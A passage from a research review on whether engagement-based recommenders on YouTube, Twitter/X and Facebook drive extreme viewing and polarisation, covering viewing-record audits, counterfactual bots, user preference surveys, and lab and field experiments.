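| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that kind | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One visit in 10,000 met all four conditions. Critics of the rabbit-hole story tend to quote this column, and defenders of the story could quote the other one, since 3% of a country's adults in about five months would be millions of people. Both columns are correct, but the last condition is strict because it excludes anyone who had subscribed to a similar channel, even if YouTube had originally introduced them to it. The extension also did not record viewing on phones. For these reasons, the researchers describe their count as a lower bound.

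The recommender did offer more extremist videos to people who were already watching one. On pages showing an extremist video, 41.1% of recommendations led to another, while on mainstream pages recommendations of extremist videos were very rare. The recommender therefore seems to have served an existing audience more than it recruited a new one, but a steady supply can still matter if it keeps people watching who would otherwise have stopped.

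### Bots that copy a person and then stop

A viewing record mixes the user's taste with the recommender's influence, and a sock puppet audit has no real user's taste to compare with. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined viewing records with sock puppets in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from records of 87,988 Americans' desktop computer activity between October 2021 and December 2022. Thirty-two came from centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched some far-right videos. Far-right viewing histories made up only about 1% of their wider sample, so they over-represented such viewers to have enough to study.

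For each history, four logged-in bots watched the person's first 60 videos in order. At that point YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot, the control, continued with the 60 videos the person really watched next. The other three stopped imitating the person and followed a rule:

- always play the top suggestion in the sidebar
- pick at random from the first 30 sidebar suggestions
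- pick at random from the first 15 suggestions on the homepage.

The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, with positive numbers for the right, and compared the averages:

gap = control bot's score − rule-following bot's score

Suppose the person's next 60 videos average 0.20, and those of the bot that plays the top suggestion average 0.12. An ordinary audit would record only the 0.12 and might conclude that YouTube was pushing this user to the right. But the person went further right than the suggestions did, and in the comparison the gap of 0.08 is attributed to the person's own choices. If the bot's average had been higher than the person's, that would have been evidence that the recommender was pushing the user to the right.

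On average the gap was positive under all three rules. It was small for centrist viewers and widest for those who watched the most far-right material. With the top-suggestion rule, each far-right video among the first 60 widened it by about 0.003, so 30 such videos would add 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the scores. Homepage suggestions were more moderate than the sidebar's. Results were similar for far-left viewers, and when the bots subscribed to the person's favourite channels. People who had just watched several far-right videos in a row went on to watch more of them than the bots did, which suggests that a burst reflects a change in the person's interests and that the recommender doesn't overreact to it.

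A further experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user's viewing does. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within roughly 30 more videos, the sidebar's suggestions were indistinguishable from those a centrist would get, even when the bots had started with 120 far-right videos instead of 30. The homepage's average slant also became moderate after about 30 videos, but a few far-right suggestions still appeared after 90, and they persisted for longer when the bots had watched more far-right videos. Someone who loses interest in such videos can therefore escape them fairly quickly if they keep watching something else.

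The researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how the recommender responded. They also gave every video on a channel the same score, so the method would miss a move from a channel's milder videos to its harsher ones.

A more basic limit is that the control bot replays the choices of a person who was using YouTube with its recommendations switched on. The experiment therefore shows that passively following YouTube's suggestions would make most partisans' viewing more moderate, but not what they would watch if YouTube made no suggestions. If a sidebar has nine mainstream suggestions and one extremist one, a bot that picks at random will play the extremist video one time in ten, while a person who likes such videos may play it every time. The large positive gap correctly shows that the person chooses extremist videos more often than the bot, but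 without the sidebar the person might never have heard of the video.

### Whether demand explains extreme viewing

Several of these researchers believe that demand explains most extreme viewing, with creators providing videos that people already want and look for. Munger and Phillips argued this in 2019. As Ledwich and Zaitsev summarise their account, people became more radical for reasons outside YouTube, and creators responded to the new audience. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also treat individual preferences as central. They cite research finding that after Parler, a right-wing social network, was closed, its users found as much conspiratorial material on other sites.

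The 2020 viewing records support this view, since attitudes strongly predicted viewing. Chen and colleagues had answers to a 2018 survey on hostile sexism for 851 participants. Their model predicts 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week for a person with the lowest possible score and 383 minutes for one with the highest, although the second estimate could plausibly be from 76 to 1,933. The survey came before the recorded viewing, but some participants had presumably been watching YouTube for years by 2018, so their attitudes may not have come before all of their viewing.

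Nearly all the data on YouTube's recommendations come from after January 2019, when the company began demoting borderline videos. If the demotions worked, researchers should have found few rabbit holes in 2020 even if there had been many in 2016. Someone who discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would appear in the later data to have sought it out. Chen and colleagues report that one earlier set of viewing records, from 2016 to 2019, showed a similarly concentrated audience, with 36% to 41% of views of alternative and extreme videos coming from outside YouTube. This makes it less likely that the recommender was the main route to these videos even then. But those records don't include the recommendations people saw, and nobody outside YouTube can rerun the old software to reconstruct them.

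Bots also have no preferences for recommendations to change, so the method can't detect the preference shifts that the theories of Jiang, Kalimeris and others depend on. It takes the person's taste as given and measures what the recommender adds to it. If months of earlier recommendations had helped to form that taste, the method would still attribute it to the person.

The last reply is that the recommender also influences the supply of videos, as YouTube's reply girls showed in 2012. All four bots choose from a catalogue that it has already shaped. A recommender could steer each viewer towards the milder videos available and still make the whole catalogue angrier by rewarding anger, and an audit that compares viewers at one moment would not detect the change.

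Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, looked for this kind of influence between creators and viewers. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking whether they would support illegal or violent action on issues such as abortion and immigration. Of those with usable viewing records, 52 had become markedly more willing to support such action and 286 had changed little. The first group watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more grievance language than the second group did. The channels the first group favoured produced videos with 39.8% more angry language than the channels they watched less.

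That last difference may have little to do with extremism. News channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox, made up 70% of the favoured group and 34% of the other, and news is angrier than entertainment. The 52 people's exposure to anger also fell during the year their views hardened.

To see whether creators were leading viewers or the reverse, the researchers tested whether anger in new videos helped predict anger in what people watched a few days later, beyond what earlier viewing predicted, and then ran the same test in the other direction. For the 52 people, anger in new videos and anger in viewing each predicted the other three days later. Language about power and about hostile outsiders in new videos predicted the same language in later viewing, but not the reverse. A feedback loop between creators and their audience could produce these results, but so could a major news event that creators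 covered a few days before viewers watched videos about it, and the study year included Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Six of the 24 tests gave a significant result, where chance alone would produce about one, but Chandio and Nithyanand reported whichever lag gave the strongest result for each test, which makes false positives more likely. They also had no record of what YouTube recommended, so even if the loop is real, the ranker's part in it is unknown.

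## Surveys of what users think of the posts a feed picks

To learn whether people want the posts a ranker picks, researchers can show them posts from their own feeds and ask. Audits and viewing records can't show this. Researchers usually take some posts from a person's engagement-ranked feed and some from a baseline, such as a chronological feed, and compare the person's answers about the two sets. Both feeds belong to the same person, so differences between people can't explain a difference between the feeds. The baseline also reflects whom the person follows, so extra anger in the ranked feed isn't simply the result of following angry people.

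Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their behaviour implies they want. Engagement rankers rely mainly on revealed preferences. If the two matched, people would say they wanted the posts the ranker chose for them.

### Twitter in February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 806 American Twitter users, five months before the company became X (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension copied the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed.

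Participants then rated the posts, about twenty in all, in random order. For each one, they reported what emotions the author expressed, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. For political posts, they also judged the slant and any hostility towards the author's opponents, and said whether the post made them feel better or worse about each political side.

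The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings typically vary. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average post in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of posts in the chronological feed.

| Measure | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political posts | +0.75 |
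| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers, all posts | +0.27 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Readers' wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

One of the predictions that Milli and colleagues registered in advance failed. They expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because a platform wants its users to come back. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The results were in the same direction when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 judge the posts instead, so readers' misjudgements of tone are unlikely to explain them.

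The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to whether engagement is a good proxy for what users want. Twitter's own randomised trials had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet survey participants only slightly preferred its posts overall, and they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. The gap for political posts is modest, but these are the posts that matter most for polarisation.

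The comparison may understate the ranker's influence. People follow accounts they found through the ranked feed, and people who post learn which kinds of posts the ranker promotes, so the chronological feed already reflects some of the ranker's effects. But participants reported their feelings immediately after reading each post, and a slightly worse opinion of the other party may fade within hours.

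A later experiment found a difference in the opposite direction. In late 2023, Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, 2024) gave 243 X users a week of the algorithmic feed and a week of the chronological one. News links in the algorithmic feed went to outlets that were less extreme and less in line with the user's own politics. But the researchers rated only the outlets, and fewer than one post in a hundred in that feed linked to news. A post can link to a moderate newspaper and still insult the other party, so this result and the earlier one could both be right.

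### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third feed. A post scored 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the reader wanted less like it, and the ten highest-scoring posts made up the new feed. If a reader wanted more like seven posts, was indifferent to six and wanted less like the other seven, the new feed would contain the first seven and three of the six, picked at random.

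The feed ranked by users' stated preferences contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked one. However, almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side, and the fall in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat would typically see fewer posts by Republicans and fewer insults aimed at Democrats, but about as many insults aimed at Republicans. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed more pleasant while separating the two sides further.

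When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. In the example, this change would affect only the three places left for posts the reader was indifferent to. A real platform would have far more than twenty posts to choose from. Readers might welcome civil posts from the other side, but this pool may have contained few of them, since engagement ranking had supplied about half of it.

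Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found less sign of one-sidedness. They asked 20 young American adults to build an ideal news feed for an invented person from 15 Facebook posts. The participants built feeds about as politically mixed as one ranked by engagement, and favoured more trustworthy sources. But the researchers had balanced the posts, and people may choose more variety for someone else than for themselves.

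### Personal values on X in 2024

Epstein and colleagues studied whether the posts X amplifies match users' values, which is a broader question than whether someone wants a particular post. They found that X amplified posts at odds with those values. They measured how much each participant cared about 19 basic values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition, pleasure, caring for others and protecting nature. They then examined which posts X promoted from the "Following" feed to the "For You" feed in September and October 2024. These posts all came from accounts the participants followed, so posts by strangers can't account for the result.

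A language model labelled the values in each post. People often disagree about these labels, so the team trained the model to predict which values a particular reader would see. Their earlier paper, *Whose Values?* (2025), describes the training data of 32,370 judgements by 1,079 people. The model's predictions matched a reader's judgements better than other people's judgements did.

For each participant, the researchers compared two rankings of the 19 values, one by importance to the participant and the other by how much X amplified posts expressing them. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. The average correlation was −0.15. For the posts available from followed accounts, before X selected among them, the average correlation was 0.30. People had followed accounts that broadly shared their values, and X then amplified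 the posts that fitted those values less well.

The researchers also recorded what participants did on X over the next 24 hours.

| Values compared with the person's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded reactions, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that arguing with a post therefore brings more such posts, and that this feedback loop would affect Democrats more if they more often saw posts they wanted to dispute.

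The evidence for this loop is limited. The analysis of personal reactions covered 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, it included only about 65 replies from both parties combined. The study also observed the feeds without changing them. In a replication, the correlation with amplified posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The evidence for a difference between the parties is therefore stronger than the evidence for any mismatch for Republicans.

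The correlations also don't show that X learnt what each user disliked. Epstein and colleagues estimated one amplification figure per value for the whole sample, then compared those figures with each user's priorities. X tended to promote posts about tradition, security and following rules, and to demote posts about caring and dependability. A ranker that did this to everyone alike could produce the same correlations, and it would suit Republicans better if they gave tradition and security higher priority. The study's finding is therefore weaker than the one reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), which opens by saying that X's algorithm learns what people hate and shows them more of it. Epstein told the outlet that the party difference might arise because there are more right-wing posts or because Democrats are more willing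 to argue, and declined to guess which.

X could test this by lowering the weight on replies for a random group of users and checking whether their feeds matched their values better. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, described a similar change in August 2026. Bier said that angry replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", and that X had reduced it about tenfold the month before by giving predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight. The feedback-loop explanation predicts such a fall, but Bier published no data with the claim. X also released new ranking code in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), so the figures from 2023 and 2024 describe older versions of the feed.

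Ranking by values would produce a very different feed. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people set sliders for the values they wanted to see. The resulting ranking put any two posts in the same order as the engagement ranking only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epstein, who also worked on that system, warned that such feeds could become "value echo chambers". Milli and colleagues similarly found that ranking by stated preferences could reduce contact with the other side.

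### Whether people mean what they say

Both studies measure the gap between what people engage with and what they endorse, and both depend on people saying honestly what they want. A person may tell a researcher that they want calm, accurate news because it sounds better than wanting gossip. Kim and colleagues had participants build a feed for an invented person partly to reduce this pressure. In the Twitter study, though, people's answers weren't especially flattering. The feed built from their stated preferences kept insults to their opponents, which someone trying to look fair-minded would have rejected along with insults to their own side.

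Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested whether people benefit when recommendations match what they ideally want to read. They trained one model to predict which news articles people actually wanted to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. They then randomly assigned 6,488 people a recommendation from one of the models or an article picked at random. Where the two models disagreed, 52% of people chose to read the "actual" recommendation and 40% the "ideal" one.

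Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. Readers of the "actual" articles enjoyed them more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale), but readers of the "ideal" ones felt better off (3.91 against 3.20) and said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service. This suggests that stated ideals predict something of value to the reader. But people who exaggerate their interest in personal finance may also exaggerate how much an article about it helped them, and nobody had to pay the price they named.

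Small inconveniences can also stop people from acting on the preferences they state. *Compass* (2026) notes that few users build a custom feed even on platforms that allow it. They may not want one very much, or the tools may be tiresome to use. To separate real preferences from answers that make people look good, researchers could give people several weeks with each kind of feed, without telling them which was which, and then require them to keep the one they chose. Browser extensions make this feasible. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), for example, 9,386 people kept one active for at least a week.

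### Whether behaviour shows what people want

The opposite objection is that people's behaviour shows what they like more reliably than their survey answers do. Someone who says they dislike political fights but reads every one may enjoy them. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) examined this in a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although doing so took time and earned them nothing.

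The researchers then asked participants how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts in a future task. If clicks reflected enjoyment, people should have accepted less money for the toxic posts. They appeared to want more for a hateful post, though the evidence was only suggestive. Swearing did not significantly change the amount they asked for, and participants found a post with swearing more entertaining than a similar clean one. People may therefore click on hateful posts out of curiosity about something unpleasant, while a click on a post with swearing may be a fair sign of enjoyment.

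Wang's team found a similar gap over a longer period. During their week with the algorithmic feed, people loaded about 700 more posts and reacted to about 20 more than during their chronological week. Their average satisfaction with X was almost identical, at 3.21 and 3.23 out of 5. This fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which longer visits aren't necessarily better for the user. Satisfaction had been higher, at 3.38, in an earlier week when people could switch between feeds, so having a choice may have mattered more to them than which feed they used.

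A stronger test would record which posts people click on in their own feeds and how much they would pay to keep each one, then ask the same people a month later which posts they were glad to have seen. If people who clicked on hostile posts also paid to keep them and did not regret seeing them, their behaviour would be a better guide than their survey answers to what they want.

### Who took part

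Participants in both main studies were Americans who had agreed to install software that read their feeds. In the Twitter study, 53% were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a national election survey. The main results held for left-leaning and right-leaning readers separately, so the high share of Democrats probably did not cause them. Epstein and colleagues matched their sample to national figures for ethnicity, gender and party. Both samples could still be biased if people who distrust a platform's ranking are more willing to let researchers inspect it.

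Kalra (2024) studied the behaviour of 5 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, though not what they wanted to see. The study found that replacing the platform's ranker with random selection reduced both exposure to toxic posts and use of the platform.

A platform could deal with self-selection by asking a random sample of users in many countries a short question under a few posts in their feeds, then comparing the people who answered with those who didn't. Many platforms already run such surveys. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many firms use predicted survey answers in ranking and that this can make users more likely to keep using the platform. The companies could therefore repeat the Twitter comparison on a representative sample without asking anyone to install anything.

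## Laboratory experiments on ranking and opinion

A platform has only one history, so nobody can see which posts would have risen if its first users had reacted differently. In an experiment, researchers can run several copies of a platform from the same starting point. They can also randomly assign people different rankings and ask about their opinions afterwards.

### One music chart, eight histories

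For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. In two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, chose songs to listen to, rated them and could then download them for free.

In each experiment, the site randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. People in a world could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

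In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than in the independent group, and different worlds had different hits. To measure how much the worlds differed, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. If a song had 2% of the downloads in one world, 3% in another and 7% in a third, the differences would be 1, 4 and 5 percentage points, an average of about 3.3.

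Some of this variation would occur by chance, since each world had only about 800 to 1,000 downloads in total. The researchers therefore split the independent group 1,000 times into random halves, each about the size of a world. The halves differed from each other less than the worlds did, so seeing other people's choices must have added to the variation. Quality still mattered, since songs that were very popular in the independent group rarely did badly and the least popular rarely did well. Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible.

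In the first experiment, the site arranged the songs in a random order for each person, so the download counts were the only influence. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, a simple form of popularity ranking. Hits were bigger and harder to predict in the second experiment. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers ran the experiments one after the other with different people. Women and girls made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second.

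The music market experiment had no personalised recommender, and everyone in a world saw the same download counts, so it is strong evidence that social cascades can occur without any prediction of individual tastes. It is not evidence of polarisation, since people in the same world had no reason to divide into camps.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, swapped the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular and popular ones unpopular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

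### When an early lead lasts

In other experiments, options that gained an early lead by luck soon lost it. In one, researchers gave the less popular of two options a false lead of about 110 choices to 10. The less popular option still finished behind on all seven questions, most of which were about taste. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues reanalysed this experiment and two others in *The marginal majority effect* (2026) to find out when a less appealing option can keep its lead.

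Gelastopoulos and colleagues compared two quantities. The first, d, is the difference between two options' chances of attracting the next person when they are equally popular. The second, M, is the jump in an option's chance when it goes from slightly behind to slightly ahead. They proved that if M is larger than d, the less appealing option can stay ahead permanently.

Suppose 45% of people choose song A and 55% choose song B when the two are level, so d is 0.10. If taking a narrow lead raises A's share of new choices from 35% to 55%, M is 0.20. Most newcomers now choose A and keep it in front, and under the theory A has at least a 13% chance of ending up ahead for good. If the lead had raised A's share only from 42.5% to 47.5%, most newcomers would still have chosen B, and A would have tended to fall behind again.

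In the three experiments, the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one trial on 28 of the 29 questions where M was larger than d, and on 5 of the 26 where it wasn't. The researchers mostly estimated M from the same trials, so these results are better evidence that the theory explains past results than that it can predict new ones. The theory does suggest why ranking by popularity matters. An option that overtakes its rival on a ranked list also moves to a better position, which could make M larger.

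In one of the three experiments, by Macy and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans in eight worlds said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues, after learning which party's supporters had agreed more often so far. On 19 of the statements, the party that was less likely to agree without this information agreed more than the other party in at least one world. Early answers therefore helped determine which party took which position. But people learnt only which party was ahead, not by how much, which makes a lead harder to overturn. Someone who follows their party when answering a survey may also not hold that view a week later.

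### News lists that change with each click

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues tested a ranker that rewards engagement and shows different lists to different groups. They built on a model by Germano and colleagues in which people with extreme views like and share more.

Researchers first recruited 432 Americans in 2025 to measure how people use a ranked list. For each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), participants placed themselves on a five-point scale from strongly left to strongly right. They then saw ten labelled articles about a single event, two for each point on the scale, picked one to read, and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

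The articles were in random order, and each place higher on the list made an article about 9% more likely to be clicked. The top article was therefore about twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one (1.09⁹ is about 2.2). Compared with chance, centrists chose centrist articles about twice as often, and people at either end of the spectrum chose articles from their own end about 1.5 times as often. People at the ends said they would like or share about half of the articles they read, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

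In the main experiment, with 1,534 more people, each choice changed the ranking for those who came later. A click with a like or share added these points to the article's score:

reader's own group: 1 + η

each of the other two groups: (1 − λ) × (1 + η)

Readers were grouped as left, centre or right, and each article had a separate score for each group. A click without a like or share added 1 point to the article's score for the reader's own group and 1 − λ to its scores for the other two, where λ is the degree of personalisation. A like or share earned an extra reward, η. The neutral version set both η and λ to zero, so everyone saw the same list and only clicks counted. The other version set η to 100 and λ to 1, so an article shared by a right-leaning reader gained 101 points on the right's list and none on the others.

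D'Ignazi and colleagues ran each version three times for each topic, with about 250 participants per run. The table shows the average position of each kind of article, where 1 is the top of the list and 10 the bottom.

| Article | Neutral list | Left's list | Centre's list | Right's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
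| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

Centrist articles did best on the neutral list. With personalisation and rewards for engagement, left-leaning and right-leaning readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often and on centrist articles 15% to 20% less often. Centrists' choices didn't change significantly. People chose articles further from the centre on all four topics, although the difference was not significant for climate change. The gap between what the left and the right chose widened on every topic except gender policies.

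Each person used a list only once per topic, so their tastes had little chance to change. Those in the personalised version chose more extreme articles because earlier readers had moved these articles up the list. They saw only the order of the articles, whereas people in the first music experiment saw download counts without a meaningful order. Either the order or the download counts alone can therefore keep a cascade going.

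The experiment can't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of rewarding engagement, because the researchers only switched both on or both off. In their simulations, each had an effect on its own, and personalisation had the larger effect on the gap between left and right. Three runs per version were too few for a significance test that compares whole runs, so the researchers compared individual clicks, even though these depend on earlier clicks in the same run. They got the same pattern of significant results when they grouped the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

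The simulations used behaviour from the first experiment to predict the results of the second. The correlation between predicted and observed results was 0.88 both for how extreme people's choices were and for the gap between left and right, and 0.97 for the share of clicks that each group gave to each kind of article. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because people prefer articles from their own side under any ranking, and the first experiment had already measured that preference. The results support the model of how choices and rankings affect each other in this task. They are weaker evidence about real platforms, where a like is more than an answer to a survey question and people can scroll past everything.

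### A copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured people's opinions as well as their choices. In four experiments, 8,883 Americans used a website that looked like YouTube and contained real YouTube videos. The first experiment was about gun control and the others about the minimum wage.

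In the first three experiments, participants answered a survey and returned about a week later to watch videos. After an opening video, they chose each subsequent one from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. They had to watch at least 30 seconds of each. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered another survey immediately afterwards.

The researchers randomly gave some participants balanced recommendations, with two videos on the same side as the one just watched and two on the other. To imitate a filter bubble, they gave others slanted recommendations, with three on the same side and one on the other. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from either side at random.

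Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. Slanted recommendations also lengthened the average session by 7.3 minutes among moderates who started with a liberal video in one experiment, but shortened it by 4.9 minutes among moderates who started with a conservative video in another.

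These changes in viewing are smaller than one might expect from a three-to-one slant, because the slant followed the last video watched and one choice from the other side reversed it. If someone starts with a conservative video and picks at random from slanted recommendations, the next four videos have a 75%, 62.5%, 56% and 53% chance of being conservative. The average is about 62%, which is 12 points more than with balanced recommendations, or about half an extra conservative video over four choices.

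Opinions on policy hardly changed. Liu and colleagues averaged the survey answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Slanted recommendations changed this score significantly in only two cases, both in the third experiment. Conservatives became 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. Neither effect appeared in the second experiment, which was also about the minimum wage. The researchers found no significant effects on affective polarisation or trust in the media.

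The fourth experiment tested whether a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos changes viewers' opinions. When Liu and colleagues analysed real recommendations on these topics, they found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones, so they built their own sequences that became steadily more extreme. Participants could not choose what they watched. Those shown increasingly extreme videos did not differ detectably in their views on the minimum wage from those whose videos stayed equally extreme. Moderates did respond modestly to whether their sequence was liberal or conservative, so the survey could detect some persuasion.

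Liu and colleagues answer the possible objection that 23 minutes is too short to change anyone's mind by pointing out that most experiments of this kind are much shorter. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal that published theirs and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Some brief videos have changed people's views even on immigration and welfare. However, many persuasion experiments compare people who saw a message with people who didn't, whereas both groups in this experiment saw videos from both sides, in slightly different proportions.

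### Effects too small to find

Liu and colleagues calculated that their first three experiments each had an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the true effect on the policy score was 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. The experiments would often have missed smaller effects. In the first experiment, the score came from five questions with five possible answers each. It would change by 0.04 if 16% of people moved one step in the same direction on every question and nobody else moved.

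An average can also hide large changes in a few people. In the 2020 viewing records, about 0.6% of participants did most of the extremist viewing. If the same share of people in an experiment moved from one end of the scale to the other, the average would change by only 0.006. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule out effects on a small, susceptible group.

These laboratory experiments can't rule out slow effects. Suppose each session moves a viewer's opinion by 0.01, which is too little for the experiments to detect reliably. The total change after many sessions depends on how much of the accumulated change remains when the next session begins.

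| Share of the change that remains | After 1 session | After 10 sessions | After 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Half | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If nothing fades, 50 sessions move the viewer half the length of the scale. If half of the change fades between sessions, the total change never exceeds 0.02. Liu and colleagues measured opinions immediately after a single session, so their results are compatible with every row.

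*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, mentions a further survey about a week after the first two experiments. The researchers didn't analyse it because they had found no substantial effects on attitudes in the survey taken straight after viewing. The later survey might have shown whether the influence of the opening video lasted, but it would not have settled whether effects build up over repeated sessions, since the tenth video about the minimum wage may contain little that a viewer hasn't already heard.

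The experiments are good evidence that an evening of slanted recommendations does not radicalise ordinary viewers. They are weaker evidence about YouTube's overall effect on politics, because they covered only two policy issues and the recommendations didn't draw on each person's viewing history. The researchers also kept the supply of videos largely fixed, so creators could not respond to what viewers chose.

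### Why rankings change more easily than opinions

About 250 people were enough to reshape a list of news articles, but political videos produced little detectable change in the attitudes of the thousands of people who watched them. One reason is that a new list has no history, so a few early choices can reorder it, whereas most adults have heard arguments about gun control for years and a few more videos add little.

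The experiments also differed in whether participants could affect one another. In the music and news experiments, each choice changed what later participants saw, so small differences could build up over hundreds of people. In the YouTube experiments, one person's choices had no effect on anyone else's recommendations. Liu and colleagues therefore tested how a given slant affects viewers, but not how much viewers' reactions might increase the slant.

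The two sets of results are compatible, because a cascade can make feeds more extreme without changing anyone's mind. The political experiment by Macy and colleagues comes closest to showing a cascade in opinions themselves, but it had no ranker and recorded only what people said at the time. To test the whole loop, researchers would need to bring people back for many sessions, let their reactions reorder one another's feeds, and measure their attitudes again weeks after the last session. Trials on live platforms have at least followed people for longer than one sitting.

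## Field experiments that change people's feeds

In a field experiment, researchers alter the everyday feeds of randomly chosen participants for days or months, then compare their attitudes with those of the other participants. Platforms can run these experiments with their own software. Outside researchers can pay people to change a setting or install a browser extension that rearranges the feed before they see it.

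### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics and Meta staff jointly ran a set of large trials around the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis and received no payment, and Meta could not block publication.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their affective polarisation and other political attitudes did not detectably change.

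Another trial removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months, which reduced the political news they saw. It had no detectable effect on their political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Andy Guess, who led both studies.

In the third trial, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied echo chambers, first measuring how common they were. The median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources.

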